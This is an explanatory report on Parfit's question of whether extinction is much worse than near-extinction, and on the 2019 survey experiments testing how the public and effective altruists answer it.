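# How ordinary people judge human extinction compared with near-extinction

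## Parfit's three outcomes and what they test

Human extinction would happen if everyone died or people stopped having children. Near-extinction is a catastrophe that kills most people but leaves enough survivors for humanity to recover. Most people who compare the two think extinction is worse, but a number of moral philosophers disagree with the general public about how much worse. Psychologists first measured that disagreement in experiments published in 2019.

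The question in those experiments comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. On the closing pages of a long book about rationality, personal identity and future generations, Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), asks the reader to compare three outcomes:

1. peace;
2. a nuclear war in which 99% of the people then alive die;
3. a nuclear war in which everyone dies.

Parfit assumes that a war killing 99% of people is worse than peace, and that a war killing everyone is worse still. He then asks which of the two differences is greater. He writes that most people believe it is the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believes the difference between 99% and 100% is "very much greater".

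Parfit makes his claim about what most people think in a single sentence, without giving evidence or explaining why they would think so. Later writers call it a prediction because nobody had checked it at the time, and the 2019 experiments confirmed it.

Parfit defends his own view at greater length. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If humanity survives, its history so far may be a tiny part of all civilized history. Parfit compares that whole possible history to a day and says that only a fraction of a second has passed. (Five thousand years out of a billion comes to a little under half a second.) After a war that kills 99% of people, the rest of that history can still happen. The argument works only if the remaining 1% would rebuild, though Parfit does not spell this out. If the survivors died out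 within a few generations, humanity would lose the same future in the second and third outcomes.

Parfit argued that two very different groups would start from this fact and agree with him. Classical utilitarians judge an outcome by its sum of happiness minus misery, so to them extinction is terrible because it prevents all future happiness. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness. They care about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress toward a just worldwide community. The highest achievements of these kinds would probably come in later centuries, so extinction would prevent them.

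Parfit adds that the greatest progress of all might come in non-religious ethics, which many people had studied systematically only since about 1960. Coghlan, in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, a 2014 magazine essay, takes this to be Parfit's primary reason and proposes to widen it to literature, law, medicine and the rest of human achievement. The title of Parfit's section, which mentions the history of ethics, gives that reading some support. But Parfit presents progress in ethics as an example of the second group's ideal goods, and he gives the utilitarian reason as well.

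Parfit cites Sidgwick for the utilitarian view, a little loosely. He says Sidgwick described the destruction of mankind as the greatest of conceivable crimes, but in *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) describes "a universal refusal to propagate the human species" in those terms. In a passage about celibacy, Sidgwick asks whether one person may choose to stay childless when it would be a disaster if everyone did. He concludes that one person may, because there is no danger of everyone following. The crime he imagines involves no killing, and its badness, for a utilitarian, lies in the loss of the lives, achievements and happiness that would have followed if humanity had survived. Parfit's nuclear war combines that loss with billions of deaths, which makes it harder to interpret.

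### Why the question is about differences

Ranking the three outcomes does not show whether someone cares more about the deaths or the lost future. Someone who counts only deaths will rank peace best and extinction worst, because 100% is more than 99%, and someone who cares chiefly about the lost future will give the same ranking. They disagree about which difference is greater. The person who counts deaths must choose the difference between peace and 99% dying, since going from 99% to 100% kills only one more person in every hundred, while the person who cares chiefly about the future will choose the difference between 99% and 100%, because only extinction takes the future away.

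This report uses two terms from *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), the first experimental test of Parfit's claim. The *first difference* is the gap in badness between no catastrophe and near-extinction, and the *second difference* is the gap between near-extinction and extinction.

They also changed Parfit's wording in three places. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because the pleasant associations of peace might have swayed the answers. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. And they lowered the share of people who die in the middle outcome from 99% to 80%, to make recovery more plausible. With that last change, going from no catastrophe to the middle outcome kills four times as many people as going from the middle outcome to extinction, compared with ninety-nine times as many in Parfit's original. A person who counts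 only deaths still has to choose the first difference as the greater one, but by a much smaller margin.

Schubert and colleagues classify a participant as finding extinction *uniquely bad* if they judge the second difference to be greater than the first. This is a technical sense, so "most people do not find extinction uniquely bad" does not mean that most people are fairly relaxed about extinction or think it no worse than other disasters.

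Suppose someone rates the badness of no catastrophe at 0, near-extinction at 100 and extinction at 190. This person thinks extinction is nearly twice as bad as the death of most of humanity, and might accept large sacrifices to prevent it. They still do not find it "uniquely bad", because the difference between near-extinction and extinction (90) is smaller than the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction (100). The 2019 paper makes this distinction easy to miss, because its introduction glosses "uniquely bad" as "much worse" than catastrophes that kill nearly everyone, and the person in this example would agree with that.

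The measure also records only which difference someone thinks is greater, not by how much. Parfit, who called the second difference "very much greater", would give the same answer as a participant who thinks it is only slightly greater.

### Two views about people who never exist

Whether the lost future should count at all is a question in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes containing different people or different numbers of people. Parfit introduces it with the example of a couple deciding whether to have another child. The child's life would be well worth living, and its existence would leave the couple and everyone else, on balance, neither better nor worse off. Some people think it would be better if the child existed, while others see no moral reason to have the child.

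People who hold the *total view* answer yes. On this view, an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, so future happy lives count in full. This tends to make the second difference enormous, because so many people might live later. Schubert and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which he considers conservative, of at least 10^16 future human lives of normal length, more than a million times the number of people now alive. But the answer depends on the future being good on balance. If it held more misery than happiness, the total view would imply that losing it was better.

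On the *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. Jan Narveson, an early defender, held that making people happy is good for them, but making happy people is morally neutral. The people who would have lived after an extinction never exist, so their absence is worse for no one. The second difference then consists only of the deaths of the last 1% (or 20%, in the 2019 version), which are fewer than the deaths in the first. The person-affecting view therefore tends to imply that the first difference is greater.

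Someone who holds this view still has reason to care about extinction, because everyone who dies in the catastrophe counts. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes a position of this kind called "restricted neutrality". Under this position, extinction in itself makes things neither better nor worse, other things being equal, and what matters is doing the best one can for each person who does or ever will exist.

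Parfit was satisfied with neither view in its simple form. He thought there was a strong reason to resist the total view, because it leads to what he named the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living would be better. So it is a mistake to treat his judgment about the three outcomes as the total view applied to nuclear war. A utilitarian can reach that judgment by adding up happiness, but someone who cares about the ideal goods can reach it without calculating a total.

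Parfit's main objection to the simple person-affecting view concerns policies that change who is born. If a society uses up its resources, people lead different lives, meet different partners and conceive their children at different times. After a few generations, everyone alive is someone who would not have existed under a more careful policy. Their lives are worse than the lives other people would have had under that policy, but still worth living, so the wasteful policy is worse for no one. Parfit still thought it plainly objectionable, and concluded that a principle that cannot explain why is inadequate. In Appendix B of *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) likewise argues that person-affecting views appeal in some cases but often lead to conclusions that are hard to accept.

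The label "person-affecting" also covers views other than the simple one. Parfit describes "wide" person-affecting principles, which hold that causing someone to exist with a life worth living benefits that person. On the version that adds these benefits together, extinction deprives people of a vast sum of benefits, and the second difference can again be greater. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, build on a later paper in which Parfit argued that coming into existence can be good for a person even though it is not better for them than never existing. They suggest that future people might therefore have a claim to be brought into existence, though not one equivalent to the claims of people who already exist. Below, "person-affecting view" means the simple form, on which failing to create happy people is no loss.

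Even philosophers who agree that extinction is especially bad disagree about why. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference from extinction is that others will outlive them. Some philosophers think this matters because of the number of flourishing lives still to come, but there are other explanations.

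Members of the public can answer the three-outcome question without holding any of these theories. Someone may choose the first difference because they firmly believe that people who never exist lose nothing, or because they never thought about the next billion years. Both people give the same answer, and much of the later argument is about how to tell these cases apart.

### What researchers had asked before 2019

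Before 2019, researchers who surveyed the public about extinction asked whether and when it would happen. In *Cognitive representations of the future*, Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad (2006) surveyed 572 people in 24 countries online, and about 45% believed that humanity would become extinct. When respondents heard the word "future", they thought, on average, of a point 15 years away (the median was 10). They could picture the future only about 15 to 20 years ahead, while Parfit's argument involves thinking about a billion years.

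Tonn (2009) reports the same 45% in *Beliefs about Human Extinction*, from almost 600 respondents. Many of those who expected extinction thought it could come within 500 to 1,000 years, and others put it at least 5,000 years away. Secular respondents were more likely than Protestants to expect extinction. The expectation was also more common among older people and those who thought humans had little control over their future. Schubert and colleagues cite the 2006 and 2009 papers as two studies, but the papers' figures match so closely that they probably come from one survey, carried out in 2004.

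A later survey used a much nearer date. In early 2013, Randle and Eckersley (2015), in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, surveyed 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They asked how likely it was, on a scale from 0 to 10, that humans would be wiped out within the next hundred years. Of the respondents, 24% put the chance at 50% or more. The share was 30% in the United States and 19% in Britain, and it was twice as high in the youngest generation as in the oldest.

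Randle and Eckersley also asked how likely it was that "our existing way of life" would end in the same period, and 54% put the chance at 50% or more. Many respondents evidently distinguished a collapse that some people survive from one that nobody survives. This is close to the distinction between Parfit's second and third outcomes, but the question was about how likely each was, and a person can think extinction very unlikely but still incomparably bad.

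Other researchers had studied why people neglect rare disasters or put off acting on climate change, but they mostly had in mind catastrophes well short of extinction. Schubert and colleagues found no earlier studies of how bad the public thought extinction would be. Philosophers had often cited and discussed Parfit's claim about most people, as Schubert notes in a blog post also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, but for thirty-five years nobody had put the question to the public.

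## The 2019 experiments and their main result

Before asking Parfit's question, Schubert and colleagues checked whether people think human extinction is bad at all. For Study 1, they recruited 210 Americans and excluded 27 who did not finish or who failed a question testing whether they were paying attention. Of the remaining 183 participants, 143 (78%) called human extinction bad when asked to choose between "bad" and "not bad". On a scale from 1 (definitely not bad) to 7 (definitely bad), the average rating was 5.61.

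Participants felt at least as strongly about preventing extinction. On average, they rated the need for humanity to prevent its extinction at 6.01 out of 7, and their own moral obligation to help at 5.69. They also tended to consider funding work on extinction risk more important than funding areas such as education, health care and social security (5.43, with 4 as the midpoint). They did not have to give anything up to answer this way, so the funding result is weak evidence of what they would sacrifice. Still, the 2019 paper's main finding does not mean that people are indifferent to extinction.

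About one in five participants did not call extinction bad. The question allowed only two answers, so this group includes both people who would welcome extinction and people who think it neutral. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues offered participants in the United States and China a third answer, "neither good nor bad". Between 66% and 70% called extinction bad, and fewer than 10% called it good. So most of the one in five in 2019 were probably neutral.

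People in Study 1 who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse (a correlation of 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Participants on average expected the future, if humanity survives, to be about as good as the present (4.48, where 4 meant "about as good"). Schubert (2018), in the talk *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, mentioned a preliminary study in which people expected the future to be slightly worse than the present. The typical respondent in either study does not seem to imagine a near-perfect future.

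The link with population ethics was weaker. People were asked whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better, and their average answer was near the middle of the scale (4.45). Those who leaned toward yes were only somewhat more likely to find extinction bad (a correlation of 0.22). These correlations do not show what causes what. For example, disgust with humanity might make someone both gloomy about the future and less troubled by extinction.

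Study 1 cannot show whether people object to the deaths or to the lost future. Schubert and colleagues needed the three outcomes to separate these two objections.

### Who answered the three-outcome question

For Study 2a, the largest study, Schubert and colleagues recruited 1,301 British people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. They excluded 50 for not finishing or for failing an attention check. The remaining 1,251 had an average age of 37, and only 35% were women. The paper calls them the general public, which is fair if it means people who are neither students nor specialists, but they were not representative of the British population.

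A computer randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the question. The result relevant to Parfit's prediction comes from the 257 people who got the *control version*, the plain three-outcome question with no mention of the long term. The other four groups, of about 250 people each, answered altered versions.

Study 2b repeated all five versions with Americans. The researchers recruited 994 people and excluded 139 (14%, compared with 4% in Britain), which left 855, of whom 49% were women. In the 2018 talk, Schubert said that the team typically found its American participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Study 2c was much smaller, with 196 students at the University of Oxford, whose average age was 24. Of these students, 99 answered the control version.

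### The wording

Participants in the control version read three outcomes, labeled A, B and C. Outcome A was "There is no catastrophe." Outcome B was "There is a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population." Outcome C was the same sentence with 100% instead of 80%.

Each of the three changes to Parfit's text affects how much the result can prove. If outcome A had been "peace", a word that Schubert said people respond to warmly, participants could have judged the first difference greater, as Parfit predicted, merely because they like peace.

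The researchers left the catastrophe unnamed because they were interested in extinction itself and saw no reason to specify a cause. A nuclear war, for example, also raises questions about who started it and who deserves blame, and participants who are angry about that might care less about how many people survive. But participants had to picture their own catastrophe, and different people may have pictured very different ones.

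Changing the share of people killed from 99% to 80% leaves far more survivors, which makes it much easier to believe that they would rebuild. In 1984, 1% of humanity was a little under 50 million people, and in Parfit's example they would be living in the aftermath of a nuclear war. In 2019, 20% of humanity was about 1.5 billion people, close to the world's population in 1900.

Using 80% instead of 99% also made the experiment a harder test of Parfit's prediction. It puts more deaths in the second difference, and it gives participants who care about the lost future less reason to think that near-extinction would destroy it too. Both effects should push people toward calling extinction uniquely bad. If a majority still chooses the first difference at 80%, a majority would presumably choose it at 99%, although the control version did not test that.

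Schubert and colleagues list only these three changes, but they also added the word "immediately", which is not in Parfit's outcomes. This makes the comparison cleaner, because participants don't have to guess how many more people would starve afterwards. It may also have drawn attention to the moment when everyone dies.

The control version does not contain the words "extinction", "humanity" or "recovery". Participants had to work out that a catastrophe killing 100% of people ends human history and that one killing 80% probably does not. This inference is not difficult, and Parfit's three outcomes do not spell it out either. But Parfit immediately follows them with an argument about the next billion years, whereas participants in the control version had only the three short sentences.

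### First a ranking, then the two differences

Participants first ranked the outcomes from best to worst. The paper calls a ranking *expected* if it places no catastrophe as best and 100% dying as worst. Parfit had assumed this order, but Schubert and colleagues let participants disagree, and some ranked the outcomes differently.

Only people who gave the expected ranking went on to the next page, where they saw the three outcomes again. They read that the researchers now wanted their views on how much better A is than B, and how much better B is than C. They then chose which difference was greater "in terms of badness", the one between A and B or the one between B and C. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad.

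Removing the others was reasonable. Someone who thinks it would be better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to struggle on would see going from near-extinction to extinction as an improvement, so it makes no sense to ask them whether that "difference in badness" is the greater one. But the removal also means that the published percentages describe only the participants who already agreed that extinction is the worst outcome.

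After the 2018 talk, an audience member asked Schubert about the people who gave other rankings, whom Schubert had estimated at about 10%. Schubert answered that online surveys always produce some responses that are hard to understand, and was reluctant to draw conclusions from them. This explanation is plausible for the Americans, since 12% of those who answered the control version gave another ranking. It is less convincing for the Oxford students, since 34 of 99 did.

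Carelessness probably doesn't fully explain this. Only 15 of the 97 students who answered a version in which the survivors go on to a utopia gave another ranking. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap between two randomly assigned groups. Some students in the control group may have imagined life after the catastrophe as so miserable that they preferred extinction.

### The result

In the control version, most people who gave the expected ranking thought the first difference was greater, as Parfit had predicted. The percentages in the last column are shares of the people in the column before it.

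| Sample | Answered the control version | Gave the expected ranking | Found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 257 | 213 (83%) | 50 (23%) |
| American public | 164 | 144 (88%) | 27 (19%) |
| Oxford students | 99 | 65 (66%) | 24 (37%) |

Across the three samples, 321 of 422 people (76%) chose the first difference. The gap between the British and American figures is small enough to be due to chance. If sampling error is the only source of error, the true share who find extinction uniquely bad is plausibly between 18% and 30% among people like the British participants, and between 13% and 26% among people like the American ones.

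The student result is much less precise. With only 65 answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 49%, so the majority for the first difference could be very narrow or nearly three to one. The paper describes the students' minority as "slightly larger" than the minorities in the two public samples, but at 37% it is almost twice the American figure. The students were younger and attended a highly selective university, but the study cannot show whether either fact explains the gap.

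It also matters who is in the denominator. Of all 257 British participants who answered the control version, 163 (63%) gave the expected ranking and then chose the first difference. For the Americans the figure is 117 of 164 (71%). So Parfit's "most people" holds in both public samples even if one counts everyone who was left out of the second question as disagreeing with him. It does not hold among the students on that count, because only 41 of 99 chose the first difference. (Only 24 chose the second, so the students hardly supported Parfit's own view either.)

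Schubert and colleagues preregistered their studies of the British and American public, meaning that they publicly filed their plans in advance. This makes it harder to run many analyses and report only the favorable ones. They report no preregistration for Study 1 or the student study. They posted the data, analysis code and materials online, and they mention five supplementary studies that further supported the findings.

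The team that ran the British study also ran the American and student replications, with the same procedure and the same wording of the control version. These replications are good evidence that the British result was not a fluke or specific to British Prolific users. But they cannot show whether people would answer the same way if another team described the three outcomes in its own words.

*Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, Schubert's 2024 book with Lucius Caviola, simplifies these results slightly. It reports that around 80% of participants in two online studies found the first difference greater, where the exact figures are 77% and 81%. It leaves out the students and describes the middle outcome as "nearly everyone dying", which fits Parfit's 99% better than a catastrophe with 1.5 billion survivors.

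ScienceAlert, in an article republished from Futurism, wrongly reported that most people were more bothered by losing 80% of humanity than by losing all of it. Everyone who answered the question about differences had just ranked the death of all humanity as the worst outcome. They thought the step from no deaths to 80% was bigger than the step from 80% to 100%. The article also implied that more than 2,500 people ranked these three outcomes, but that is roughly the number of participants in the whole paper. The control version was answered by 520 members of the public and students, 422 of whom went on to compare the differences.

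Warren (2019) describes the two steps correctly in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, an account for the British Psychological Society. But Warren also writes that people share Parfit's view once they have to go beyond their gut feeling. This is an interpretation of the results from the other versions of the question, and we can't tell from the control version whether people were giving a gut feeling or a settled opinion.

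In the blog post about the study, Schubert wrote that the majority judgment "wasn't particularly stable". In both public samples, a larger share found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers asked about zebras instead of people, described sterilization instead of death, reminded participants of the long term, or promised a utopian future. People disagree about what those changes show.

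## The view that people overlook the lost future

In the blog post about the study, Schubert and colleagues explain their main result by saying that people who meet Parfit's question for the first time look at the immediate harm, which is greater in the first difference, and do not think about what would have followed.

The explanation is plausible, since the control version mentions only the deaths. Few people have had reason to think about the question before, and in the 2006 survey people took the word "future" to mean a point about 15 years away. People also commonly leave things out in this way. Someone comparing two fires in a farming village might count the burned houses and forget that the second fire also destroyed the seed for next year's crop. They would change their answer if a neighbor mentioned the seed, though they cared about the crop all along. If the public's answers are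 like this, most people may value the same things as Parfit but have left one of them out.

Schubert and colleagues write that the control group's answers need not be people's considered views, and that people who reflected more carefully might agree more often that extinction is uniquely bad. The researchers do not claim that most people would. If they are right, reminding people of the future should change many answers, and people who think hard about the question should answer differently from those who don't.

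### A reminder of the long term

In the reminder version, participants saw the same three outcomes as in the control version. In four sentences added below the outcomes, the researchers asked participants to keep the long-term consequences for humanity in mind while ranking. Participants read that humanity could have a long future if it avoids extinction, even after a catastrophe that kills many people, since the survivors might recover. They also read that humanity has no future if everyone dies.

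The table shows what share of the participants who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. The Oxford students did not get the reminder version.

| Sample | Control | Reminder | Utopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 97 of 193 (50%) | 165 of 215 (77%) |
| American public | 19% | 58 of 147 (39%) | 105 of 157 (67%) |
| Oxford students | 37% | – | 63 of 82 (77%) |

The reminder roughly doubled the share in both countries. Among everyone who answered each version, including people who gave other rankings, the share rose from 19% to 39% in Britain and from 16% to 33% in the United States.

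Half of the British participants chose the second difference after reading four extra sentences. This effect is more impressive given what the choice implies. Someone who counts every death equally and chooses the second difference must think that the lost future outweighs the extra deaths in the first, which come to 60% of humanity (80% minus 20%), or more than 4.5 billion people in 2019.

But the reminder alone did not lead a clear majority to choose the second difference. In Britain, 97 people chose the second difference and 96 chose the first. In the United States, 58 chose the second and 89 chose the first, and sampling error is unlikely to explain why fewer than half of the Americans chose the second. These results do not fit Warren's claim that people share Parfit's view once they go beyond their gut feeling.

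The result also limits how much of the control answer forgetting can explain. In Britain, 77% chose the first difference in the control version, and 50% still chose it with the reminder. If the reminder corrected all the forgetting and had no other effect, forgetting accounts for about a third of the original majority in Britain and about a quarter in the United States. Those who still chose the first difference with the reminder did so soon after reading that extinction leaves humanity no future.

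A defender of the explanation can answer that four sentences are unlikely to have much effect. Participants read them on one page and compared the differences on the next, and people can read that humanity "could" have a long future without picturing one. After the 2018 talk, Schubert recalled that someone else had run informal studies with much longer texts that included ethical arguments, and that the effect seemed fairly strong.

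People do recognize the lost future as important when someone points it out. Coleman and colleagues gave Americans a list of possible reasons why extinction would be good or bad. Of the reasons it would be bad, participants most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. The first two concern more than the immediate victims. But these ratings don't show which reasons people would have thought of without the list.

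Schubert and Caviola's 2024 book describes an experiment on charitable giving with a result similar to that of the reminder. Participants chose between giving $100 to a charity that works on present problems, such as global poverty, and one that works to prevent future problems, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Only 34.5% chose the future charity. Other participants first imagined a person living 200 years from now and said how that person would want people today to donate. Of these, 47.5% chose the future charity, so a narrow majority still preferred the present one.

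### A promise of a very good future

In the utopia version, the researchers also told participants what would happen afterward. If there is no catastrophe, humanity lives for a very long time in a future that is better than today in every way, without war, crime or depression. If 80% of people die, humanity eventually recovers to its original size and then enjoys the same future. If everyone dies, no humans will ever live again, and all human knowledge and culture disappears. Since the good future follows both no catastrophe and near-extinction, it adds little to the difference between those two outcomes but a great deal to the difference between near-extinction and extinction.

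Here clear majorities in all three samples found extinction uniquely bad. Counting everyone who gave another ranking as disagreeing still leaves majorities of 67% in Britain, 60% in the United States and 65% among the students.

The utopia version differs from the reminder in kind, not just in strength. The reminder draws attention to something that participants could have worked out from the control version. Schubert said in the talk that it added no really new information. This is nearly right, although a participant who had assumed that the survivors could never rebuild did learn that they might.

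The utopia version adds the facts that recovery is certain and that the future will be both long and wonderful. A participant who thought carefully about the future in the control version, and expected it to be short or miserable, would have good reason to answer differently in the utopia version without having overlooked anything.

The utopia result is therefore poor evidence about what people overlook, though it is good evidence about what they value. It counts against the idea that most people give no weight to the lives of people who don't yet exist, because someone who strictly held the person-affecting view would keep choosing the first difference however good the future was. But it does not show that most people would find extinction uniquely bad given the future they actually expect, which in Study 1 was about as good as the present.

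Schubert and colleagues attribute the rise from 50% to 77% in Britain to the quality of the future, but they changed at least three things at once. They made recovery certain, made the future very good, and spelled out the loss of all knowledge and culture. In the talk, Schubert mentioned doubts about recovery as well as pessimism about the future. None of the five versions combined certain recovery with a future much like today's world, which would have helped to separate the two. Schubert also called the utopia text a very strong manipulation, and said it was not obvious that quite as many people would find extinction uniquely bad if the text were a bit weaker.

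The utopia figures may be too low in one respect, because people do not always accept a thought experiment's assumptions. In *The long term future*, an online survey of 403 college-educated Americans, respondents compared two equally happy civilizations, one with ten billion people in every generation and one with one billion. Seventy-four strongly preferred the smaller one, most often citing resources and crowding, although the question had ruled out resource depletion and overpopulation. Some of the people who chose the first difference in the utopia version may likewise not have believed in the utopia.

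### Whether people who reflect answer differently

Participants in the British and American studies also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is five cents. A high score suggests a person tends to check their first answer before giving it.

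In both countries, participants with higher scores were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest this could mean that deliberate thought leads people to Parfit's answer and intuition to the opposite one.

The link is fairly weak, though. The printed British figures are inconsistent, but the American ones imply that each extra point on the test multiplies the odds of finding extinction uniquely bad by about 1.2. If 19% of people who fail every puzzle gave that answer, about 29% of people who solve three would give it, and a large majority of them would still choose the first difference.

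This correlation also cannot show that reflection changes minds, because the researchers compared people who already differed in many ways. High scorers tend to be better with numbers, for example, which might affect how they handle a question about the difference between two differences. And because the researchers calculated the correlation across all five versions together, it may reflect high scorers reading the added texts more carefully.

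Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of population ethics*, found a similar link in questionnaires about whether to have a child. Among at least some respondents, the more reflective were more likely to say that the child's good quality of life would be relevant. This makes the link described above less likely to be a fluke, but Spears's finding is also a correlation and has the same weakness.

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested whether reflection changes people's judgments, though on a different question. They asked Americans to compare imaginary civilizations, such as one of 1,000 people at the highest possible level of happiness (+100) and one of 100,000 people at +70. They randomly assigned participants either to answer quickly and follow their gut reaction or to think long and hard. They told the second group that they might end up agreeing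 or disagreeing with their first reaction.

Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the smaller civilization) to 7 (definitely the larger one). When the larger civilization had 100,000 people at +70, the average was 3.51 in the gut group and 4.21 in the reflection group. When it had a billion people at +50, the averages were 2.91 and 3.55. So reflection made people give more weight to total happiness, which must be true if the overlooked future explains the control result. A second experiment found a similar shift.

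But the shift was small. The instruction accounted for about 2% of the variation in the answers, and in three of the five comparisons between happy civilizations the reflection group still leaned toward the smaller one. The examples also involve no deaths, so a participant might come to care more about total happiness and still think the deaths of 80% of humanity matter more than the lost future. The instruction would suit Parfit's question well, because it prompts people to think without suggesting what to think about.

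Reflection can also strengthen a first reaction. Schubert and Caviola describe an experiment in which prompting people to think more deliberately and less emotionally weakened their preference for dogs over pigs but strengthened their preference for humans over animals. They take this as a sign that many people endorse the priority of humans deep down. The control version doesn't show whether reflection would make people more or less likely to choose the first difference.

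Training in careful reasoning may not change what people prioritize. Coleman and colleagues gave some Americans 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the likelihood of a disaster by the harm it would do. Afterward they prioritized preventing extinction over issues such as health care and education no more than an untrained group did. The study was about how to spend limited resources, so it bears on Parfit's question only indirectly.

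### People who had already thought about extinction

For Study 3, Schubert and colleagues studied people who had probably thought a lot about extinction. They recruited 196 people through social media groups about existential risk and the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. They kept the 83 who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, then excluded 12 who failed an attention check. The remaining 71 had an average age of 31, and 14% were women.

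Of the 28 people who answered the control version and gave the expected ranking, 24 (86%) found extinction uniquely bad without being reminded of the future or promised a utopia. In the utopia version, 35 of 37 (95%) did, a difference that chance could easily explain. By comparison, only about a fifth of the public found extinction uniquely bad.

Reflection may explain this, but people who already felt that losing the future was the worst part of extinction may have taken up the cause for that reason. Schubert and colleagues themselves suggest that this judgment may be a key reason people devote themselves to preventing extinction.

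Prior exposure to the argument may also explain the responses, since many participants probably knew Parfit's question and the answer that people in their movement tend to give. When Schubert presented the results at an effective altruism conference in 2018, the audience heard that some of them might have taken the test. Someone who learns an argument and accepts it has, in a sense, reflected on it, but they may have heard mostly one side.

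These explanations are hard to separate because the researchers selected people for a commitment closely related to the answer they were testing. Similarly, a survey of campaigners against the death penalty would not show what the public would think of executions after reflection.

Answers from the 113 recruits whom the researchers left out could have helped distinguish selection from reflection or exposure. These recruits came through the same channels and had presumably met many of the same arguments, but most had presumably settled on another cause. Reflection or exposure would look more likely if they had also chosen the second difference, and selection would look more likely if they had answered like the general public.

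Long reflection does not lead everyone to Parfit's answer. Narveson and other defenders of the person-affecting view have surely thought about future people for longer than most participants in these studies. Study 3 supports the more modest conclusion that people's answers to the three-outcome question are related to the causes they support outside the survey.

### Whether the added texts lead the witness

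The best evidence that people overlook the future comes from the reminder and utopia versions, but the added text in both favors one answer. Participants told to remember the long-term consequences can guess what the researchers are interested in, and some may give the answer they think the researchers want. Schubert said that the utopia text "hammered home" the difference between the outcomes.

Readers of *The long term future* raised a similar problem with that survey. Its respondents first read a passage arguing that future generations matter as much as the present one, and then mostly agreed that they do (an average of 5.79 out of 7). These readers pointed out that people tend to agree with any positive-sounding statement. They recommended adding statements of the opposite view and a comparison group that read no passage.

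The 2019 experiments are more convincing. They included a control group that read no added text. Participants chose the greater of two differences instead of rating their agreement with a statement, and neither text told them which was greater. The reminder is also accurate, since humanity has no future if everyone dies, and it is hard to test whether a consideration matters to people without mentioning it. Even after reading the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans chose the first difference, so the pressure cannot have been overwhelming. In Britain, the share who found extinction uniquely bad also rose clearly when the researchers described zebras instead of people, or sterilization instead of death, without mentioning the long term.

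These replies make it unlikely that a wish to please the researchers explains the whole effect. But the reminder drew attention to only one consideration, so the answers it produced may not reflect what people would think after considering everything relevant. No version reminded people equally strongly of the victims. Participants read that a catastrophe kills 80% of the world's population, but not that this means more than six billion people, or that nearly every survivor would lose family and friends. After the 2018 talk, Schubert told an audience member that the team had not considered a version that stressed the suffering.

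Adding a reminder of the victims to the control version would not reveal much, because only 23% of the British participants found extinction uniquely bad there and the share could not fall far. It would be more useful to give the same people two reminders, one about the long term and one about the dead. If half of them still found extinction uniquely bad, it would be much harder to argue that the original reminder had worked by biasing the question. If the share fell back toward a quarter, the original rise to 50% would look more like a result of mentioning only the long term.

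## The view that people put the victims first on purpose

After reading the reminder, half of the British participants and about three-fifths of the Americans still chose the first difference. Some may not have absorbed the reminder. Others may have understood it and decided that billions of deaths matter more than a future that nobody will be there to miss. If so, the public and Parfit disagree about values, and further reminders will not change most people's answers.

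The case for this view starts from the idea that people who die in the catastrophe have plans and families who need them, and lose the rest of a life already under way, whereas someone who never comes into existence loses nothing. Many people rely on this distinction in smaller matters. A couple who decide against a third child don't usually think they have done anything comparable to letting a child die, even if they are sure the third child would have been happy. The first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second, so a person who reasons like the couple has good grounds to choose it.

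People who put the victims first can think the lost future is a real loss and still give it less weight than the extra deaths in the first difference. They don't need the strict person-affecting view, on which failing to create happy people is no loss at all. Their moderate position is easier to defend than the strict one but harder to test, because someone who holds it might still judge the second difference to be greater if the future were good enough.

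### Whether researchers' values are unusual

Some existential risk researchers doubt that their colleagues' values are widely shared. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticize what they call the "Techno-Utopian Approach", which they consider the most influential in the field. They say it rests on three beliefs: that it is valuable to explore ways of living beyond the human (transhumanism), that we should maximize total well-being (total utilitarianism), and that in some situations we ought to do whatever we expect to be best for the very long run (strong longtermism). They write that the approach is "not representative of what most humans alive now believe".

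This claim is about the three beliefs combined, which they call "likely a rare view among the global population". They are more cautious about the belief that matters most here, that potential future lives count as much as existing ones. They say it "may also be unintuitive to many" and ask for more surveys. They think it may be safe to assume that most people want to avoid extinction, and they say that a view isn't wrong just because it is unrepresentative.

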